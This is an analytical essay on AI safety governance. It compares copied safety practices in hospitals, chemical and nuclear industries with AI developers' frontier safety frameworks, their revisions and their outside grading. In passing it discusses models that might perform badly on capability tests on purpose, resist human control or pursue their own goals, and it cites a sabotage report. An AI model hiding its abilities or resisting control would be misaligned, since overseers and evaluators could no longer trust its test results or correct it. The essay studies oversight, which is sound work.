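A law gets a company to follow its written policy when outsiders can detect violations and make them expensive. SB 53 partly meets this condition. An engineer who sees the company skip a promised test can report it with legal protection, and the attorney general can then sue. This discourages decoupling, but it does nothing about weak tests that a company runs as promised.

Research on employers suggests that outside pressure also needs to favor the practices that work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tracked 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which anti-discrimination measures were followed by more women and Black employees in management. Measures that made particular people responsible for results, such as a dedicated officer or a task force, did best. Training managers about bias did little. Courts and consultants had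 treated all these measures as signs of good faith, so the law had given employers no reason to prefer the ones that worked.

AI laws mostly rely on requiring developers to write a safety document. Legislators in several states and officials in Brussels now ask for the same sections that three companies had chosen by 2024, and a developer with a better idea has to fit it under those headings. Some standardization is useful because regulators cannot compare documents that have nothing in common. But regulators may end up checking only that the headings are there, as courts came to check only whether an employer had a grievance procedure.

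Illinois's requirement that developers accept outside evaluation is the provision most likely to prevent that, depending on what the evaluator has to do. Confirming that a framework exists and that staff followed it doesn't test whether its practices work. An evaluator who is allowed to rerun a test with better methods and publish the result can show that a practice every developer shares fails to detect the danger it is meant to detect.

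## What became of copied practices in other industries

An evaluator can show that one shared test fails, but AI developers don't yet have a long enough record to show how often copied practices fail, or why. American hospitals, chemical companies and nuclear plants have copied quality and safety practices from one another for decades, and researchers have followed the results. Because organizations decide for themselves whether to adopt a practice, the researchers could not run experiments, and adopters may have differed from other organizations beforehand.

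### Hospitals that adopted early and late

Total quality management is a management method that spread from manufacturing. Managers expect staff in every department to keep recording errors, tracing their causes and changing how they work. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used a survey and archival records on more than 2,700 American hospitals to find out which version of it each hospital had adopted and what the hospital gained.

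Early adopters customized the programme and became more efficient, while late adopters took the version that had become standard and gained legitimacy. Tolbert and Zucker had observed when cities reformed but not how the reform affected them, so this study was a more direct test of the idea that early and late adopters benefit differently from the same practice.

*Customization or conformity?* predicted that hospitals whose programmes were closer to the standard version would have more legitimacy but less efficiency, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article. It also predicted that, among early adopters, a hospital whose alliance partners already had a programme would depart further from the standard, while among late adopters such a hospital would follow the standard more closely. The results supported these predictions. Early partners may have passed on what they had learned, while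 later ones may have passed on mainly an idea of what a proper programme looked like.

The hospital findings do not prove that conforming made late adopters less efficient. Hospitals with the most waste to cut had the strongest reason to adopt early, and later adopters might have gained little from any version of the practice. Efficiency is also not the same as patient safety.

Other research also suggests that the same practice can turn into different things in different organizations. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) discuss how organizations adapt a practice as it spreads, and cite Mark Zbaracki's study comparing what organizations said about total quality management with what they did under that name.

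Conformity looks more profitable when researchers pool the results of many studies. In the meta-analysis *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, Lander and Heugens (2009) found that organizations that adopted the common template improved both their symbolic performance (how favourably outsiders judged them) and their substantive performance (mainly profits and market value). A 2007 version of the analysis found only the symbolic gain, so the substantive gain may depend on which studies they included and how they combined them. They also found that social structure had only a weak influence on what organizations did, which suggests that managers have more choice than the phrase "iron cage" implies.

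Neither kind of performance shows whether a safety practice prevents harm. A company that uses a popular safety certificate to win contracts will report higher profits even if it has as many accidents as before. When most of the harm would fall on other people, researchers have to measure the harm itself. The best-known attempt concerns chemical plants.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association created its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The worst event of the decade was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. Nash, who studied codes of this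 kind, observed that trade associations had imposed them only in industries that citizens and governments distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of enforcement was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another.

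King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Some 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's pollution with the amount they estimated for a facility of its size in its branch of the industry.

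Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. They had the most to learn from other members and the most need of protection. King and Lenox point out that a member accused of causing damage could say it had followed accepted practice. They compare the programme to a smoke screen, because outsiders have more trouble picking out the bad companies when every company follows the same code.

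The industry's total emissions, weighted for danger, fell by almost half over the period, so comparing only members before and after 1990 might have made Responsible Care look effective. King and Lenox compared the change among members with the change among other chemical companies. The table shows how much faster each group cut its emissions each year from 1990 onward than in 1987 to 1989. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of four versions of their model.

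| Version of the model | Non-members, rise in yearly rate of reduction | Members, rise in yearly rate of reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, compared with one another | 10.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Companies, each compared with its own past | 11.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Facilities, compared with one another | 13.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Facilities, each compared with its own past | 19.3 points | 10.7 points |

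Non-members' improvement sped up more than members' in every version of the analysis. King and Lenox suggest that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

Their second measure tracked each company's position relative to others of its size and branch. Members improved more slowly on this too, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable once King and Lenox compared each company with its own past. That comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left, so it could easily miss an effect. King and Lenox therefore claimed with some confidence that membership had not sped up improvement, but were cautious about saying that membership had slowed it down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

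The codes covered more than emissions. King and Lenox did not study accidents but suggested that later researchers should. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found a much lower rate of accidents at members' plants than at comparable plants of non-members. In a companion study, they found that members' plants emitted more pollution than comparable ones. These findings could both be true if members focused mainly on preventing harm to their own companies. An explosion can kill a company's workers, wreck its equipment and appear on the news, while routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours and seldom attract notice.

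The association eventually replaced the codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report had credited this research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. So criticism led to a stronger version of a copied practice, but the weak version had lasted about a decade. The industry also had unusually good public data, and King and Lenox warned that such a study would have been impossible in many other industries.

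### Certificates and promises

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. Like Responsible Care, it requires an organization to set goals, assign responsibilities, train staff and correct mistakes, but does not limit pollution. Unlike the original Responsible Care, it requires an outside audit before a company's system can be certified.

*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified sites reduced their emissions more, even after the study adjusted for earlier pollution and for the chance that cleaner companies were more likely to seek certification. The "weak sword" is the audit, since the standard does not require companies to publish the findings. Compared with the results for Responsible Care, this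 suggests that outside audits can help even when their findings stay private, though the studies differ in their samples and methods.

In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that they chose how fully to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. Two suppliers with the same certificate might therefore treat their waste differently if only one of them had a buyer who visited.

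Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies that promise to police themselves do so. They followed American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies made these promises under an EPA policy that reduced penalties for those that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep their promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

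The finding about threats seems to conflict with the case for penalties. One explanation is that a company threatened with punishment makes a promise to escape it, then loses interest once the threat has passed. A company that volunteers may believe in its promise, and regular inspections then stop competitors that don't bother from undercutting it. Selection could also explain the result, because the companies that volunteered may have meant to improve anyway. In either case, a regulator learns little from a promise made under threat and has to keep inspecting afterwards.

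The finding about poor compliers is a problem for programmes like Responsible Care, which attracted companies that polluted more than their peers. If companies with poor records are the most likely to join a voluntary programme and the least likely to carry out its terms, membership will be a poor guide to which companies are careful. Lenox (2004) describes three difficulties of this kind in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*: bad performers join to hide among good ones, members neglect work that nobody can observe, and companies that contribute nothing still benefit from the industry's better reputation.

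### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led American electricity companies to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, INPO began work in Atlanta with an annual budget of $11 million. Its job was to write safety criteria, train operators, help in emergencies and inspect each participating plant every year.

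INPO membership is officially voluntary, but Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government's nuclear regulator, notes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also explains that companies cared so much about each other's plants because the Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them, beyond a first layer of ordinary insurance. The most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million. At that rate, a company with 20 reactors could owe over $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

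INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators. Devanney considers this their main advantage over government inspectors, because they knew where the problems were likely to be. INPO could also press a company that ignored its inspectors by comparing plants in front of the companies' chief executives, who could see which company was putting the rest at risk.

INPO could also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. The two could also work together, as at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the company's top executives left.

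Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drawing on well over a hundred interviews. He found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that INPO did much to change them. According to King and Lenox's summary, he thought self-regulation worked better in nuclear power than in chemicals because fewer companies were involved, government regulation reduced competition among them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a company if INPO could not persuade it.

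The evidence on INPO is weaker than the evidence from chemical plants in one respect. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and a plant that rarely has to shut down earns more money, so the companies had other reasons to improve.

People with different politics credit different causes for the nuclear industry's safety. *Insuring Nuclear Safety* appeared in a libertarian magazine that presented INPO as the prototype of a system that could replace the NRC. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, from the left, traces the industry's safety culture to the activists who opposed plants such as Diablo Canyon in California. To be credible, these activists had to learn enough engineering and law to find the faults in particular plants. The article also credits the stricter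 regulation and enforcement that followed the accident, and argues that the safety culture declined after a Republican Congress targeted them in the 1990s.

Rees's account fits better with The Nation's than with Reason's, because he describes an INPO that depended on a regulator, the NRC, in the background. Inspectors from both organizations still missed serious problems, including one that workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered in 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

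INPO has itself become a model for others. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, and warned against placing it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute created its own Center for Offshore Safety. The oil companies had copied the idea of an industry safety body but not the separation from lobbying that the commission thought essential.

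### What the copies that worked had in common

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes between policies that people don't carry out and policies that they carry out to no effect. The Chinese firms that neglected a standard they had certificates for were decoupling. A chemical company that cut its use of office paper to satisfy the pollution code had a means-ends gap, because it complied with the code but the air around its plants was no cleaner.

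King and Lenox measured emissions and did not see what happened inside the plants, so they could not tell which of the two was more common among members of Responsible Care. Most research has the opposite limitation. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers on corporate responsibility need to move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking what those programmes do for the environment and society.

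Four conditions recur where copying worked. The first is inspection by informed outsiders, without which nobody knows whether a company has carried out the practice. King and Lenox concluded that inspectors must be outsiders to judge without bias, and must know enough to investigate an individual firm. INPO only partly fits, because the industry paid for it, but its inspectors knew the job well and did not work for the plant they inspected.

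The second condition is a penalty for falling short, though it need not be a fine. Nuclear companies faced the loss of insurance, embarrassment before their peers and a referral to the NRC. In China, certified firms complied more fully when a customer threatened to buy elsewhere. Short and Toffel's results also suggest that the penalty should depend on what a company does after making its promise, since using threats to obtain the promise seems to produce weaker commitments.

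Inspection and penalties are better at making organisations carry out the practices they adopt (preventing decoupling) than at making those practices achieve their purpose (closing a means-ends gap). That is why the third condition, adapting the practice to the adopter, matters. The hospitals that gained efficiency had changed the programme to suit their own needs.

But adopters can also use adaptation as an excuse to do less. Members of Responsible Care set their own goals, and the evidence on emissions suggests that many did not use this freedom to reduce pollution faster. A hospital that fits a programme to its own problems keeps the savings, whereas a chemical company pays to cut its emissions and its neighbours get most of the benefit. Freedom to adapt is therefore safest where the adopter suffers if the practice fails. Elsewhere, adopters need inspectors who can tell a sensible adjustment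 from an attempt to avoid the work. Wijen's trade-off between strict uniform rules and local judgement is hardest to manage when such inspectors are scarce.

The last condition is that people can observe outcomes often enough to learn from them. A reactor core seldom melts, but unplanned shutdowns and excessive radiation doses to workers happen more often, and INPO could track them at every plant. Chemical companies could observe accidents in the same way. Without such signals, a company can't tell whether its adaptation has improved the practice or weakened it. In his essay for the Tuck School, King adds the related condition that effective programmes have a forum where members can discuss and revise the rules.

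AI developers are largely free to adapt copied practices, since no law sets out exactly how they must test their models. Inspections have begun, but mostly by invitation and on terms the developers helped write. Some new AI laws allow fines, but developers have no equivalent of the shared liability and insurance that gave nuclear companies a stake in one another's conduct. They can observe jailbreaks and smaller incidents, but not whether their safeguards would stop a catastrophe. There are few leading developers, and as with nuclear plants, a disaster at one would damage them all. But unlike AI developers, American electricity companies mostly served separate territories in INPO's early years, so they had little to lose by showing one another how they worked.

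## Whether AI developers carry out the practices they share

AI developers compete so directly that a promise to pause is the hardest safety promise for them to keep, since a developer that pauses may lose its lead within months. Promises to pause are therefore a good place to look for decoupling. The record contains few clear breaches and many revisions, several of them made shortly before a promise would have become hard to keep.

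### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models it had then. ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, such as those that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined. It promised to pause if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

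In October 2024 Anthropic tightened some parts of its safety policy and loosened others, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and introduced written reports on its models' abilities and safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced exact testing rules with general ones. Its reasons were that the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of well, and that exact methods went out of date. By March 2025 it had also dropped its promise to plan financially for a pause.

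In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. The same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as it first had to meet the standard.

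The largest change came with version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause and separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as commitments. Anthropic had once planned to commit to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the industry.

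Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests had proved ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold and could not use the crossing to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organization RAND had described the top level in its own security framework as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

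In return, Anthropic promised Risk Reports every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models, including some it used only internally. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it described as targets and not hard commitments. By April it had met two of them, including one to launch some ambitious security research projects. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

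Anthropic dropped another promise just as it was about to apply. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement to write the explanation.

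In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, Williams and Freund give arguments for and against Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have drawn far more attention than a report that admits the danger and justifies the release. They also think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer that it drop the promise openly, because a company that has made a promise it does not expect to honour has a reason to deny that its models have reached the threshold. They would have liked more commitments that apply whatever rivals do, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

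Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. It clarified that it remains free to pause, and it gave its independent trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. In July 2026, it stopped promising the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents had become too sensitive.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

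When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of dangerous ability, one of which is biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that testing whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, once mandatory, had become voluntary. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had also added a report on how well its safeguards work, to accompany each major release. The new version came out soon after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing.

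The strictest response in OpenAI's framework is to halt development when a model reaches the "critical" level. The revision that Astra prompted may be stricter. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, is reconsidering what a threshold should require just as its own model approaches it, when the company has the most to lose from a strict requirement.

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to more dangers. Version 3.1, from April 2026, covers models that manipulate people and models that resist human control, and applies some safeguards to models that Google uses only internally. It also adds a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less severe harm. The Future of Life Institute credited these additions, but its reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled earlier versions' promises to pause. They could not tell which body in the company could stop a release if its executives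 wanted to go ahead.

New laws have also changed the purpose of the frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a voluntary framework and a separate document that explains how they comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) describes the voluntary framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Since California penalizes a developer for breaking its own published framework, a company has a reason to put its firm promises in the legal document and its ambitious ones in the voluntary framework. Courts have not yet decided how far a state could enforce the voluntary promises.

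### Promises that depend on rivals

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written their competitors' behaviour into their policies. Anthropic's clause began in 2023 as a narrow exception for emergencies.

| Policy | What a rival must do | What the developer may or must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its own restrictions |
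| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, if it admits this publicly, overall risk does not rise and it stays more protective than others |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Be clearly far from a "highly capable" model when Anthropic has one or nearly has one | Must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
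| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Show, along with every other rival that has or will soon have such a model, that the risk is contained | Must match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Adopt a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Williams and Freund point out that the earlier clauses already made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional. Before version 3, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind.

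Under the clause, Anthropic must match its rivals' safeguards only if every rival with highly capable models convinces it that the risk is contained, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release it from that duty. Evidence about rivals is also scarce. Suppose there are four such rivals, and each has a 90 percent chance of convincing Anthropic. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If each has only a 70 percent chance, it falls to 24 percent. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all settle at strong safeguards or all at weak ones without breaking a promise.

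The clause for a developer in the lead is also limited, because a company six months ahead could delay for about six months before its lead ran out and the duty lapsed.

Both duties apply only to models that Anthropic itself judges highly capable. It would make that judgement if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's October estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic comes close to the second test, but it covered only well-specified tasks.

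Developers have attached similar conditions to their public calls for restraint. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing development. Each wanted well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

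### Comparing conduct with promises

Anthropic has published one of the few detailed accounts of where a developer fell short. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of how well models work on their own, without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
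- In one area, the tests had not been designed to leave the promised safety margin, which was equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by starting to track such gaps. In the other three cases it changed or clarified the policy, and a test that was three days late contributed to its decision to double the interval between tests. Longer intervals may well produce better tests. Still, a developer that can rewrite a rule after missing it can stay in compliance indefinitely, and outsiders learned of these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

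Outside assessments are broader but shallower. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The evidence came mainly from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The institute says it had to assume that official reports were truthful and could not assess how well companies guard their models against theft.

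The institute grades companies' frameworks separately from their testing, which it judges by completed work rather than promises. Comparing the two grades gives a rough measure of decoupling for the five companies in the index that have published a framework.

| Developer | Grade for its framework | Grade for its testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
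| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |

Three companies scored slightly lower on testing than on their written policies, one scored the same on both, and Google DeepMind scored slightly higher on testing. Each company's two grades are close, so this comparison gives no sign of widespread decoupling of policy from practice. However, it would miss any work that companies do badly in private, and the two sets of grades use different criteria. The companies with better policies also test better, which suggests that outsiders can learn something about a company's conduct from its framework, even if some of the framework's promises are weak.

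The reviewers found that none of the companies had run trials of whether access to its current flagship model helps people do dangerous things, and that almost none had obtained a fully independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The reviewers also found that xAI had numerical thresholds but no procedure connecting them to release decisions.

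The clearest mismatch between policy and practice concerned staff who report problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, and Meta and Google DeepMind have described theirs or published something close to one. The reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They were harshest about Meta, which had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing the company. Such cases matter for the rest of a safety framework because employees are often the only people who can see whether a company skipped a test.

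Research on AI ethics staff suggests that companies are more likely to keep promises tied to legal compliance or product quality. The 26 people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, could change a product when they presented a problem in those terms. They had much less success with other concerns, because they had no authority over products and found it hard to explain harms that had not happened yet. The catastrophes that frontier frameworks address have not happened yet either, so the new laws are important because they turn some of those concerns into questions of compliance. However, the interviews took place before those laws and mostly concerned everyday products.

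### Whether following the frameworks makes models safe

A developer could keep all its promises and still release a dangerous model. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards of two leading models withstood attempts at misuse, while those of two others could be bypassed cheaply. All four models came from companies with published safety frameworks.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and argues that the fault lies in the design they share. The three wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the essay represents only their own views. They argue that an AI company should estimate the total risk its work imposes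 on society and halt the work when that risk exceeds the expected benefit.

Developers' safety frameworks list identified dangers and set a threshold for each. Collman and colleagues object that this leaves out dangers nobody has listed. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company would make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. The same policy left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not yet understand them well enough. A poorly understood danger might be small, but Anthropic would have needed an estimate to know that.

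Their second objection is that developers treat a passed test as proof that an ability is absent. A test shows only the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities, and a capable model might perform badly on purpose. Suppose a new model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, and the test detects that ability nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 percent. If a stronger model starts with a 70 percent chance, the chance after a pass is about 19 percent. If that model also hides its abilities well enough that the test detects them only half the time, the chance after a pass is about 54 percent.

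A test that was reassuring in 2023 could mean very little a few years later, even if the developer ran it the same way. None of the five frameworks provided for estimating the chance of catastrophic failure. Collman and colleagues note that NASA publishes such estimates, along with the level of risk at which it would stop. They suspect that developers avoid these numbers because honest ones would alarm investors and legislators.

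Developers reply that the frameworks are early drafts. Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and said in 2024 that the science of testing was too immature to support confident predictions about safety margins. It has since conceded much of the criticism of its tests. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those results to argue that the risk is low, but passing is not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

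Williams and Freund agree that the industry should not settle on one approach too soon. This defence is sound if each draft corrects the faults that critics find in the one before. Anthropic's version 3 only partly does this. Its Risk Reports must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, which is close to Collman and colleagues' first request. But the same revision removed the commitment to stop when the risk is too high, which was their second. The essay reviewed versions that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since replaced, and an OpenAI version that went out of date even sooner, so some of its details no longer apply.

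### Drifting without breaking the rules

Organizations can also become less safe gradually while they follow their own procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, after studying the loss of the shuttle Challenger. Engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, managers became more willing to accept the damage, until they launched in freezing weather against the engineers' advice.

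Barkett and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI and identify four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, divisions within an organization that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. At Three Mile Island, operators were used to handling small faults informally, so knowledge of those faults did not spread. At Boeing, employees did much of the safety certification that the aviation regulator was supposed to supervise. Barkett and colleagues see all four causes in AI developers, which define, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

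Barkett and colleagues matched published accounts of the AI industry to the pattern they had found in three disasters, and collected no new data on AI developers. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil, nuclear power, aviation, health care and railways. The review makes the pattern more plausible in AI but does not show that it is happening there.

Anthropic's revisions are a useful test of the idea. Drift would mean missing a rule, seeing no harm and relaxing it, while learning would mean relaxing a rule because of evidence that it did not help. Anthropic's longer testing interval has features of both, since the company reported that the lapse had done little harm but also that hurried tests were worse. The exclusion of insiders was based on an argument about who was likely to misuse a model, not on years without incident.

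Few outsiders could see when NASA's shuttle managers changed what they accepted. Anthropic, by contrast, logs each change to its policy with a reason, so critics can object before an accident. But the log covers only written rules. If engineers became used to dismissing worrying test results, the log would not show it. An outside assessor who worked beside them would have a better chance of noticing.

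### Standards that fall together

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that voluntary commitments had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

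The order of events gives some support to the idea that developers copy each other when they loosen safety commitments as well as when they strengthen them. Anthropic's October 2024 revision introduced reports on safeguards and broadened the exception for careless rivals. OpenAI's revision did both six months later. Williams and Freund warned in March 2026 that other companies might use Anthropic's version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and Meta and Google DeepMind published new versions of their policies in April.

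The same record fits the view that developers are alike because they face similar problems. All four were competing harder and getting closer to thresholds that would have required expensive measures. Each would have had a reason to loosen its promise to pause even if the others had kept theirs. OpenAI's clause was already ten months old when Anthropic published version 3, so Anthropic's retreat cannot have caused that part of the decline. Copying probably made the retreats easier to defend, because a company that drops a promise attracts less criticism when the company that invented it has dropped it too.

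Standards have risen in some respects. Developers publish more about their models than they did in 2023, test for more dangers and pay more attention to models they use internally. According to Anthropic, some of its rivals have also adopted filters like its own that block help with biological weapons. These filters cost money and have a practical effect, so their spread is evidence for a race to the top. Companies have mostly strengthened their promises about what they will disclose and about safeguards they can add while still releasing models, but they have mostly weakened promises that could make them fall behind.

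The Future of Life Institute's overall grades suggest a modest decline. Of the eight companies it graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta improved. OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai did worse, and the other three kept the same grade. The institute had added headings on serious incidents and military use, which may account for some of the drop.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House's task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. How much this helps depends on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of its policy, which Anthropic says covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Audits limited to procedure would not close a means-ends gap, in which developers carry out a practice but it doesn't achieve its purpose.

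## Whether it is safer for all developers to rely on the same practices

If developers do carry out the practices they share, and auditors confirm it, a method that works would protect every developer, but a method with a hidden flaw would fail at all of them together. Whether this is safer than each developer choosing its own practices depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster.

### Four developers, one method or four

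Suppose four developers each have a 10 percent chance that their safety method fails. If they use different methods and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If all four use one method that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance of at least one failure is 10 percent.

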